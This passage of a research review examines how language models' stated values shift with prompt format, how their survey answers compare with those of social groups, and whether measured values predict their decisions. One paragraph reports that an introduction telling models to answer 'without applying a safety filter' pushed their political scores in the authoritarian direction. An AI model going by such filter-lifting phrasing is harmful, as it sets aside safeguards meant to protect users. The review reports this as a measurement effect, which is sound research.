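| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Averaged over all the changes, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for value questions. Most of the difference comes from how the prompt presents the answers. Replacing words with synonyms affected both kinds about equally, but changing the layout affected value questions much more. Kamal and colleagues suggest that the correct answer constrains the model on a factual question, while on a value question the model may treat the labels or order of the answers as hints about how to respond.

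The figures for option order look extreme. A model that always chose the same position would have a consistency of 0.25 over the four rotations of a four-option question, and 0.328 is not far above that. The figure for factual questions is harder to believe, since a model that can answer a question should choose the right option in any position. Mistakes in matching reordered options to the originals could produce such a drop, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

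Other studies give strong evidence that the order of options affects answers. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave four small models 1,613 dilemmas with two options each. When they swapped the options, Llama 3 8B kept 52% of its choices between values and 45% of its choices between actions, which is close to chance. It tended to pick the second option. When they changed only the labels, it kept about 87% of its choices. Shen and colleagues found that effects of order and labels remained after they averaged over several templates.

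Debevc and colleagues measured how the prompt affects a model's overall political position, testing eight open-weight models in 14 languages. They used 300 prompt set-ups for each model and level of compression, varying the language, introduction, instruction, answer labels and option order. Language was among the strongest influences and often moved a coordinate of the model's political position by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction and the type of answer label also mattered, while compressing the model to save memory had the smallest effect. Slovenian and Persian moved the coordinates about as much as French or German, which suggests that translation explains the shifts better than models adopting each country's politics.

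Shifts of this size can change the order of two models with close scores, but they rarely turn a left-leaning model into a right-leaning one. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had an average economic score of −2.73. One introduction, which instructed the model to accept each proposition's premise "without applying a safety filter", had a much bigger effect. In chat, it moved the social scores of all 12 model variants by 0.59 to 3.12 points in the authoritarian direction. That instruction arguably changes the question as well as its format, but an auditor could easily include something similar to get more candid answers.

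### Newer and larger models

Recent models' decisions are fairly steady when only the wording of the prompt changes. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical cases in which values conflict, such as a patient's wishes against the likely benefit of treatment. The researchers rewrote the phrases that carried the values, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. On average, fewer than 9% of the decisions differed from the model's usual one, compared with 3% when they repeated the original prompt. The paper describes the two rates as statistically indistinguishable, which does not show that they are equal.

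*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a similar result for choices between a living thing and an object, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolor out of the rain first. Across 262 pairs of original and paraphrased prompts, four models showed no reliable shift in how often they prioritized the living thing. But these paraphrases kept the two options in their original order, and the medical study also left the rest of each case unchanged, so neither result provides much evidence about option order, which had the largest effect in the tests by Kamal and colleagues.

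The evidence on whether larger models answer more consistently is mixed. Shen and colleagues found that larger models were steadier when the template, order and labels changed. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* describes two earlier studies, one of voting-advice statements and one of the World Values Survey, that also found larger models more robust but still sensitive to the prompt. Osman and colleagues found no dependable trend with size among models of up to 14 billion parameters. Agreement across the five multiple-choice prompts rose with size for DeepSeek's models, from 23% to 47%, but for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 it fell from 71% at 7 billion parameters to 55% at 14 billion. Part of the explanation may be that models often switch between taking a side and staying neutral, which counts as disagreement even though it doesn't reverse their stance.

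### Repetition, reasoning and averaging

Repeating a question verbatim does not show whether a model's answers will change with the format. Du and colleagues gave their four models the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes 40 people and asks on a six-point scale how similar the respondent is to each. Mistral 7B gave identical answers in all ten repetitions, but kept only 21% of them after small changes to the wording, spelling or options. Random picks from the six-point scale would have matched about 17%. GLM4 9B changed its answer to all 40 items at least once in ten identical repetitions, but never changed its answers to the two-option dilemmas. Du and colleagues suspect that the number of options accounts for much of this difference.

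*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate language learners, explains why repeating a measurement is not enough. A score can vary with the prompt, the model and the run. If the researcher keeps the prompt and the model fixed, their effects are the same in every run, so high agreement between runs shows only that this model is consistent under this prompt. Only varying the instrument reduces instrument error, so the same number of calls is more useful when spread over several formats.

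Greedy decoding removes the variation between identical calls, which can make a model look steadier than it is. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.51 and "disagree" 0.49, sampling returns each about half the time. Greedy decoding returns "agree" every time, until a trivial change in the prompt makes "disagree" slightly more likely and it returns "disagree" every time. Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature in the larger models left the total variation about the same, but less of it came from the model's spread over the options and more from differences between prompts.

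The decoding method can greatly change how close a model's answers are to a population's. Libovický compared the answers of four small models with the average answers of people in several countries, using the mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the distance is 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. When Mistral 7B explained its answers before giving them, its distance from Americans was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. The first figure is about the distance between Americans and some other Western populations, while the second is larger than the distance between any two of the countries. Greedy decoding gave the larger distance in all eight combinations of model and prompt. Part of this is probably arithmetic, because an average of many samples tends to lie closer to a population average than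 a single answer does. Libovický recommends dozens of samples per question.

He also recommends letting the model reason before it answers, partly because this is closer to how people use chatbots, but the effect on his measure was inconsistent. With sampling, reasoning brought three of the models closer to Americans but more than doubled EuroLLM's distance from them, from 0.059 to 0.125.

Reasoning seems to make results less sensitive to the prompt. Debevc and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen 3 models with and without their reasoning mode in 24 matched comparisons. With reasoning, the spread of social scores across prompts typically fell by 44%, and the average economic score moved 0.33 points to the left. The two modes used different temperature settings, which may account for some of the change. Because scores can differ between modes, an auditor should measure a model in the mode its users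 will have, even if another mode gives more consistent scores.

Messing notes, however, that averaging over wordings does not reduce the effects of other choices, such as the temperature or the scoring method, unless the researcher varies them too.

A questionnaire can be designed to cancel out a model's preference for an option's position or label. Debevc and colleagues asked every question in four arrangements: the original, one with the options reversed, one with the labels reversed, and one with both reversed. A model that follows only position or label then averages out at the center of the political compass, but this means a model with no consistent answers looks like a moderate. To tell the two apart, they measured the share of a model's individual answers that pointed in the left-libertarian direction. For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, the share was 0.50, exactly what chance would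 give, so its central score is not evidence of its political leanings.

### Benchmarks built for robustness

Some researchers have designed tests with stability as a goal. *GYROval*, by Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), consists of 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. It measures values on two axes, one from sacred to secular and the other from obedience to emancipation. The score is the share of answers on the secular or emancipative side. Twenty models answered each scenario at least 30 times at temperature 0, and eleven of them also took the test in Russian and, separately, at the temperature their developers recommend.

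The models' ranking stayed similar across languages and temperatures, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the English and Russian results and 0.93 between the two temperatures, where 1 would mean an identical order. The scores were less stable. Models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time when the scenario had them act as an agent and 80% when it had them judge someone else's behavior. Each role had different scenarios, so this gap reflects what the models had to decide as well as how the question was framed. Only the extremes of the ranking were stable across roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was always first or second, while T-lite, a Russian model, moved between 19th and 4th place on one axis.

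The repetitions added little information because, at temperature 0, the typical model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time. As a result, 6,750 responses were worth roughly 227 independent ones. Didenko and colleagues say that reversing the options would have been a better use of the budget. They used a single prompt template and a fixed order after a pilot study found no substantial order effect, though the pilot's records do not give its size. A word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look more secular and emancipated than it is.

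GYROval is therefore robust to changes in language or temperature, but nobody has shown that it is robust to changes in option order. A stable ranking is also of limited use to an auditor who has to certify one model, because certification depends on the level of that model's score, which did change.

*STONIC* (2026) presents the same scenarios in three formats: the model rates each option separately, chooses between options in both orders, or responds freely without seeing any options. A standard 40-item questionnaire serves as a reference. Each of 35 model configurations received 27,944 requests. Didenko and colleagues report that the results did not meet the conditions the study had set for merging the formats into one profile, which included reliability and agreement on the same items. STONIC therefore gives a separate profile for each format.

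Within the same model, the median rank correlation between the questionnaire and the free responses was only 0.04. Some of this difference must come from content, because the questionnaire covers different situations. Separate profiles for each format are less convenient than a single score, but they let an auditor pick the format closest to how people will use the model.

### The comparison with people

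One objection is that people's answers also depend on how a survey asks its questions. Survey researchers have found that people tend to favor early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. People also don't always give the same answers when they retake a survey, and *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a pooled figure of 0.78 for the reliability of their answers over repeated sittings. If surveys of people are useful despite this, surveys of models might be too.

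The usual reply is that survey designers know roughly how large these effects are and can design questionnaires to allow for them. Personality questionnaires, for example, mix items such as "I worry about things" with reversed items such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Someone who agrees with both shows *response bias*, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

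Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this design to compare 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality inventory. They describe a response as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for a normal item and −1 for a reversed one. Half the difference between a respondent's average answers to normal and reversed items, added to the midpoint, estimates the trait. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias. On a five-point scale, a person who averages 4 on normal items and 2 on reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of +1.

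People who agreed more with the normal items agreed less with the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Among models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Response bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models.

These percentages partly depend on how much the respondents differ. If developers train most models towards a similar personality, the models will differ little, and even a modest bias will account for most of the variation in their scores. But the bias was also larger in absolute terms than it was in people. The ten proprietary models were the least biased, but their typical bias was still about twice the human median on two of the five traits. Among open-weight models, the bias fell only slightly with size. Meyer and colleagues measured personality and attitudes to risk,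 so the figures may not hold for values. But many popular questionnaires have few or no reversed items and cannot detect the problem.

A lack of reversed items can make a poor measurement look reliable. If every item points the same way, a model that simply tends to agree gives highly consistent answers, so the usual reliability statistics are high. Meyer and colleagues found that the proportion of items on which trait and bias push answers in opposite directions almost entirely predicted how reliable an instrument appeared. They also showed that a researcher can manufacture a profile by choosing which items to include. Averaging over wordings does not help, because the tendency to agree is present in all of them.

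The decades of research on human respondents that survey designers rely on don't carry over to models, and findings about one model may not carry over to another. On a balanced set of questions that Didenko and colleagues cite, LLaMA 30B chose option A most often, at 35%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option C most often, at 32%. An auditor therefore has to measure these tendencies for each model.

### A poor instrument or no stable values

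If a model's stated values change with the format, the model may have no stable values, or the questionnaire may measure them badly. For comparison, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. Overall accuracy barely changed, but on some tests the models switched between right and wrong answers on more than 23% of the questions. They often answered correctly under at least one wording, which suggests that they had the knowledge but did not always retrieve it. A model could likewise have a consistent preference that some prompts fail to bring out.

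Debevc and colleagues did find a stable left-libertarian lean in the larger models they studied. In the largest Gemma and Qwen models, about 70% of individual answers pointed in that direction, averaged over 14 languages and hundreds of prompts. They built the measure so that a model that always chose the option in the same position, or always agreed, would score 50%. The format therefore cannot explain the lean, although it affects how strong the lean appears.

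There is also evidence that models' answers are coherent partly because the models recognize what a questionnaire is about. In an experiment reported in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), researchers rewrote 84 items to make their purpose less obvious. On a personality test, the share of variation in scores explained by the trait behind each item fell from 49% to 24%. On the Portrait Values Questionnaire it fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance. These drops may only mean that the rewritten items are worse questions. But if the effect is real, a model that describes itself as caring about equality may partly be giving the answer that the question invites.

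The explanation probably differs between models and questions. If a model's answers are no better than chance once position effects cancel out, the questionnaire has detected no value orientation. If a large model leans the same way across wordings, orders and free responses, an auditor can reasonably attribute that lean to the model. Other questions fall between these cases, with answers that are steady within each format but differ between formats. The auditor can still report a value orientation for these questions, since the term refers to a pattern in outputs, but only for the format that produced it.

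## Whose survey answers a model's answers match

An auditor can know a model's value orientation without knowing which groups share it. Auditors usually find this out with alignment scores, which compare the model's survey answers with people's.

### How the score works

Suppose a survey has three questions and a group has two members. A person's score on each question is 1 − d/n, where d is the distance between the person's answer and the model's, and n is the number of options.

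| Question | Options | Model's answer | First person | Score | Second person | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the government reduce income differences? | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 4 | 0.600 |
| Is it important to help others? | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.833 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Can most people be trusted? | 11 | 6 | 7 | 0.909 | 2 | 0.636 |
| Average | | | | 0.914 | | 0.745 |

The group's score is the average of 0.914 and 0.745, or 0.830.

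Wightman and colleagues divide by the number of options in their main formula, but their appendix describes the divisor as the range of the scale, which is one smaller. Dividing by the range would give the two people 0.900 and 0.700, widening the gap from 0.169 to 0.200.

The score also has no natural zero. If a model and a population both picked evenly at random from five options, their answers would be 1.6 steps apart on average, for a score of 0.68. A score of 0.6 or 0.7 is therefore not evidence of agreement, and an auditor can learn more from differences in scores between groups than from the scores themselves.

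### The first comparisons

Research on this question grew quickly in 2023. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls. For each question, it compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of the group that chose it. The score was lower the more probability would have to move, and the farther it would have to move, for the two distributions to match. If half a group answers 1 and half answers 5, a model that gives each of those options a probability of 0.5 gets a perfect score of 1, although any single answer it gives is far from the answers of half the members.

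On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Tuning with human feedback moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's ada, which had no such tuning, had an agreement score of 0.811 with very conservative Americans and 0.791 with very liberal ones. For the tuned text-davinci-003, the scores were 0.661 and 0.711 respectively.

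*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to countries, using 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The paper tested only one model, from Anthropic, and its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring the model's answers closer to those of Russians.

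Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) offered a rival explanation in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US census bureau's yearly survey and averaged the answers over different orders of the options. Models without instruction tuning then spread their answers almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. Such a model will look closest to whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. The same pattern appeared in the opinion surveys that the two earlier studies had used. Lower-income people and political moderates, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found closest to the untuned models, gave the most evenly spread answers in their categories, while widowed people and those over 65 gave the least even. The gaps between groups in these early studies may therefore reflect how evenly each group's answers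 are spread more than anything particular to the models.

### Ten models and the European Social Survey

Wightman and colleagues (August 2026) tested newer models on the European Social Survey, which researchers had used less often for this purpose. The survey's 2023–24 wave had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel, and 47 suitable questions on values and opinions. Three of the questions came in three versions each, which made 53 items. The main analysis used the 45 items that every model answered.

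The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, with one Mistral model counted twice because it ran at two levels of reasoning effort. Wightman and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times in English, with default settings and no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can add). They asked for a whole number, explained in words what the two ends of the scale meant, and took the model's most common answer.

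Average scores ran from 0.581, for GPT-5.5 and one setting of Mistral Medium 3.5, to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. The group gaps, averaged over the ten models, were smaller:

| Groups compared | Gap in alignment score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 |
| Protestants, and Muslims or Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| Most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.0385 |
| Women and men | 0.0095 |

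The gap of 0.0385 is the largest for any measure of financial circumstances, but the gap for religion was wider. Scores also rose with education and jumped noticeably between master's degrees and doctorates. People in white-collar occupations scored higher than those in other jobs, and the unemployed tended to score low. Age had no consistent effect, because some models' answers matched young people's more closely and others matched old people's.

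On a five-option question, a gap of 0.0385 is about a fifth of a step. Even the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is less than half a step. The choice of model matters more. If the average gaps hold for each model, Muslims are closer to Claude Opus 4.7 (about 0.71) than Protestants are to GPT-5.5 (about 0.60). But the gaps by income, education and occupation all favor people who are already better off, so they are unlikely to come from chance or a quirk of one question.

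Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in individual scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. This was about as much as, or more than, all 15 social characteristics explained together. Differences in social makeup do not account for the gaps between countries, since statistically adjusting every country to the same social mix hardly reduced them. Country and social characteristics combined explained at most 42.8% of the variation for any model, so people within the same group still differ widely in how well a model matches them.

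For most models, country explained much less of the variation on the 21 questions about personal values, such as the importance of tradition or of helping others, than on the broader questions. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions may pick up a country's political climate and media.

The rival explanation from 2023 could apply here in another form. A model that picked at random from five options would score 0.76 with someone who always chose the middle one and 0.60 with someone who always chose an end. That difference is three times the religious gap but would have nothing to do with values. Wightman and colleagues therefore calculated the scores of an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint. Groups did differ in how extreme their answers were, but not in a way that reproduced the main findings. A preference for middle options may explain part of the pattern for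 Mistral Large and one of the Claude models, which often chose them.

### The gaps and the prompt format

Wightman and colleagues asked each question with one template, one order of options and one language, so the gaps of 0.0385 and 0.0896 cannot be compared with the effect of changing the prompt format. They did account for variation among the 20 answers to each question. This widened the 95% interval for DeepSeek V4's average score from less than 0.001 to 0.056 but hardly changed the gaps between groups. The gaps therefore seem robust to noise between identical calls, but they could still change with the prompt format.

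The nearest evidence is in *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. The study reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

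However, a shift in a model's answers does not necessarily change a group gap. Suppose everyone in one group answers 2 on a five-option question and everyone in another answers 3. If the model answers 4, it is one step closer to the second group than to the first. If a new format moves its answer to 5, it is a step further from both groups and the gap stays the same. But if the format moves its answer to 1, the model is one step closer to the first group and the gap has reversed. Gaps can therefore stay stable despite large format effects, and only repeating the European study in several formats would show whether its gaps are stable.

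### Whether a lower score is a disadvantage

A chatbot weighs a career against family duties when someone asks it whether to take a job abroad or stay near elderly parents. If the model's priorities are usually closer to those of richer and better-educated people, its advice will fit everyone else less well, and they may not notice. Each answer does little harm, but a popular model gives millions of them. Durmus and colleagues say that a model which overrepresents some opinions could also make people's views more alike. Wightman and colleagues fear that general-purpose models may reinforce the values of already privileged people.

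The alignment score doesn't directly measure the quality of the advice a group receives. A model whose stated priorities differ from the user's can still give good advice if it first asks what the user wants. To show that a low-scoring group is worse off, an auditor would need evidence about the advice its members get.

Also, when groups disagree, a model can match them equally only by giving answers that suit none of them. Suppose everyone in one group answers 1 on a five-option question and everyone in another answers 5. Whatever the model answers, its scores with the two groups add up to 1.2. It can give one group's answer and score 1.0 with that group and 0.2 with the other, or it can answer 3 and score 0.6 with both. A rule requiring equal scores would reward the model for choosing the midpoint, which is neither group's view. It would also let a developer close a gap by lowering the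 model's score with the group it matches better.

On some questions a closer match would be wrong, and Santurkar and colleagues give the example of racist views. They describe their measure as a probe, not a benchmark that developers should optimize indiscriminately. Even a perfect match to the whole population may be undesirable, because it would give the majority's view the most weight on every question.

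Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends largely on whose life the survey question concerns. If the question is about how much tradition or security matters to the respondent, a gap between the model's answers and a group's is a reason to suspect that the model's personal advice fits that group less well. If the question is whether gay and lesbian couples should be allowed to adopt, the answer concerns other people's rights, and moving the model towards a group's average would not help the couples or the group members who disagree with that average. The alignment score gives both kinds of question equal weight. An auditor can at least report them separately, although some topics, such as parental leave, fit both kinds.

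### Models that imitate respondents

If no single set of answers can suit everyone, a model might adapt to each user. That requires inferring a person's views from a description, which models have done poorly. Santurkar and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match, but only modestly. Durmus and colleagues found that such prompts could also produce a caricature of the group. About 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. Their model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond.

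Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, separated the effect of a respondent's country from that of their personal details. Wang used two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to simulate the answers of 685 European Social Survey respondents from each of 30 countries to 42 questions. For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the simulated and real national averages. When Qwen received only a person's gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country name raised it to 0.52, and the country name alone gave the same result. Longer descriptions that included facts such as education, income and political orientation did not consistently improve the correlation.

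Within countries, the models barely predicted how one person's answers differed from another's. The median correlation between simulated and real individual answers was at most 0.028, compared with 0.210 for a simple statistical model that used five demographic facts. When Wang repeated a run, 95% of the model's variation within countries proved to be random.

Even for the national averages, only the rough order of the countries was right. Qwen's averages were too high for all 30 countries, and the average of a country's neighbors was a more accurate guess on 41 of the 42 questions. The models were small, and larger ones may do better.

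The format of the answer scale also affected the results. For most questions the prompt gave the scale only as digits, and on 11 questions Qwen ranked the countries backwards. The most negative correlation, −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. In ten of the 11, the numbers ran opposite to the direction of the question, so that 1 meant strong agreement. When Wang described the ends of the scale in words, the country name improved the ranking on most of these questions instead of making it worse. An auditor who used only digits could therefore have concluded that the model associates tolerance with the wrong countries. The prompts in the study of ten commercial models described the ends in words, so this fault is unlikely to affect its results.

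Imitation can also exaggerate the differences between groups. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o take on various identities and compared its values with those of 37,498 European Social Survey respondents. GPT-4o scored 0.58 points higher on tradition as a man than as a woman, whereas among the respondents women scored 0.11 higher than men. The gap between the political left and right on the value of pleasure was 0.74 points for GPT-4o and 0.03 for the respondents. Some of the discrepancy may come from the instruments, since GPT-4o rated replies to everyday requests for advice while the respondents filled in a values questionnaire.

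*Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares methods of obtaining multiple-choice answers from a model and reports that the match with individual respondents also varied strongly between methods. A good match with a group can be misleading too, because a model may give each answer as often as the group does without combining the answers as its members do. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore also compares the correlations between answers.

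Models predict a person's answers better when they learn from that person's actual opinions instead of a demographic description, but they still predict some groups less accurately than others. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained models on the known positions of Swiss candidates, German parties and American voters. The training generally improved predictions of their other answers, yet the models remained less accurate for people and parties in the center and on the right.

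## Whether measured values predict decisions about people

A certificate about a model's values protects people only if models that score well also treat people better. Most studies of this link test whether a single model acts on the values it endorses. An auditor deciding which models pass needs comparisons between models, which are far less common.

### Stated values and choices within a model

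Besides their format tests, Shen and colleagues checked whether a model's answers to World Values Survey items predicted how it judged actions. For each item, GPT-4-turbo wrote everyday scenarios with two opposing actions. In one, a spouse suggests taking in elderly parents, and the character either prepares a room or proposes assisted living nearby. Each model rated both actions, and the researchers correlated the ratings with the probability the model gave to the matching end of the survey scale. Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models reached about 0.4 with one way of reading the answers, while some smaller models showed no significant correlation or a negative one.

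Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure accounts for in the other, so a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91% of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Noise in the questionnaire could explain part of this, although the researchers had averaged the answers over templates, option orders and labels. The study also can't show how models behave when they make decisions themselves, because the models only rated what a fictional character might do.

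The same study tested whether a model's values respond to demographic context. It gave the models a persona from one of six countries, such as Egypt or Mexico, and measured how much closer their answers came to those of people there. The probabilities of the answer labels moved closer to those people's answers, but the written answers of Falcon, Mistral and some larger models changed little. An auditor who reads only the probabilities could conclude that a model adapts to a user's background when the user would see almost the same answer.

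Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested how models choose between courses of action. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions with four options, where each option expressed a different value, such as security or achievement. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered these questions and the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 American participants. Each correlation was calculated across only ten values, so the 95% confidence interval for 0.32 runs from about −0.39 to 0.79.

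The models in this study made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 between every pair of models, so there were hardly any differences in decisions for a questionnaire to predict. Their questionnaire scores differed more. The choices were also steadier across five wordings of the prompt, typically varying by 2.5% of their average, compared with 9.3% for questionnaire scores.

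Chatbots often answer people in several paragraphs rather than by choosing between options. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared short and long answers from five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested each model before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. For the short answers, the models chose an action in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and an algorithm built to rate players in team games estimated how strongly each model favored each of 301 values. For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important first, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

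Preferences measured from short answers correlated only weakly with those from long answers, and alignment training improved the match modestly. Preferences from long answers also changed with the number of arguments. The order of arguments is an indirect sign of preference, and GPT-4o labeled the values each argument expressed, so measurement error may explain part of the mismatch.

How well measured values predict decisions also depends on the prompt format. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs and then choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When both tests forced a choice, the two rankings of values for Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2. When the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because weak preferences no longer affected the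 ranking. When models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, since few clear choices remained. An auditor's choice of answer options could therefore determine whether values appear to predict behavior.

Stated values may also be a poorer guide in some parts of the world. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values in the context of 12 countries and 11 topics, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that opposed it. Agreement between stated values and actions, measured by an F1 score with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini. These scores overstate the gap because F1, as the study appears to calculate it, ignores every case in which the model endorsed a value and also acted on it. GPT-4o mini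 contradicted itself in only 15% of cases.

The differences between countries matter more to an auditor. GPT-4o mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. If this pattern holds generally, a certificate based on stated values would offer less protection to people in Asia and Africa.

### Comparisons between models

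*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what an auditor needs. It compares 16 models' scores on tests of prejudice with how the same models treated people. To test for sexism, the researchers gave the models a standard inventory, then had them write reference letters for men and women and counted the stereotyped words. To test for racism, they used a standard scale and asked the models to recommend neighborhoods in ten US cities to users who described themselves as Black or white. They scored each neighborhood on an opportunity index based on seven indicators, such as income and unemployment. The group gap was the difference between the average index scores of the neighborhoods recommended to white and Black users.

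Both correlations were negative. Models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to write more stereotyped letters and to show a larger racial gap in their recommendations. Yet, as psychological theory predicts, models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). A test can therefore look valid when researchers check it only against other questionnaires. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger responses learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

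The evidence against a positive relation is stronger than the evidence for a negative one. The sample is small, with sixteen models from five families, and the measure of the letters has a flaw. Its list of "communal" words, which it treats as stereotypically female, includes "him" and "her". Since "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", letters about women contain more of the listed words for purely grammatical reasons. The housing measure doesn't have this problem.

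*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) looked at open-ended advice on social dilemmas and also concluded that models' self-reports could not predict their behavior.

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) found a similar contrast in six models. They described a decision to each model and asked which group the person who made it probably belonged to, with "unknown" as an option. More advanced models showed less bias on this direct question. The models then played 100 invented characters from each group and made decisions as those characters, such as whether to leave home before a possible flood. Nearly every simulation produced significant differences between groups, and the more advanced models produced larger ones. But this experiment shows how models portray members of a group, not how they would judge an applicant from that group.

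### Political roles and hate speech

Correlations don't show what would happen if a developer changed a model's values. Assigning the model a role is a rough way to find out. Debevc and colleagues told their eight Gemma and Qwen models to answer as a centrist or as a left- or right-wing libertarian or authoritarian. Gemma 3 12B's economic score on the Political Compass Test moved from −2.73 to −7.42 when it answered as a Marxist, and to +6.94 when it answered as a supporter of laissez-faire.

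The models then judged whether posts were hate speech against one of ten groups, with 666 hateful and 666 other posts for each group. The roles affected these judgments much less. The role and its wording each accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the average probability of hate speech, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Even when the models had no role, they distinguished hateful posts from harmless ones better for some target groups than for others. The study measures this by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random hateful post a higher hate score than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column below is calculated from the study's precision and recall figures.

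| Target of the posts | Average AUC, eight models | Hateful posts flagged by Gemma 3 27B | Harmless posts flagged by Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.69 | 96% | about 67% |
| Christians | 0.67 | 60% | about 25% |
| Muslims | 0.59 | 69% | about 50% |
| Black people | 0.58 | 80% | about 63% |
| Women | 0.57 | 59% | about 46% |

Every model had its lowest AUC on posts about women or Black people. Which group is worst off also depends on the type of error. Gemma 3 27B misses 41% of hateful posts about women, while harmless posts about LGBTQ+ people are the most likely to be flagged.

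Values may still affect fairness considerably. The effect of the roles is an average over all ten groups, and the results for each group come from models without a role, so the published figures don't show whether a role widens or narrows the gaps. The two measures also differ, because a role that raised every probability by the same amount would leave the AUC unchanged but cause the model to flag more posts. The AUC gaps may partly reflect harder posts or less consistent labels for some groups.

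A role imposed by a prompt is also distinct from the model's default orientation. A model may answer a questionnaire as a Marxist and still classify posts the way it learned to in training. To test the default orientation, researchers would have to compare models' own compass scores with their performance for each group. Debevc and colleagues leave that comparison to a later version and say their experiments are not a complete fairness audit.

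Roles had a clearer effect in a smaller test, where the models judged whether 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative view of their subject. Left-wing, right-wing, libertarian and authoritarian roles each lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, while the centrist role lowered it by about 3. Taking on a strong role seems to have mattered more than which politics the role had.

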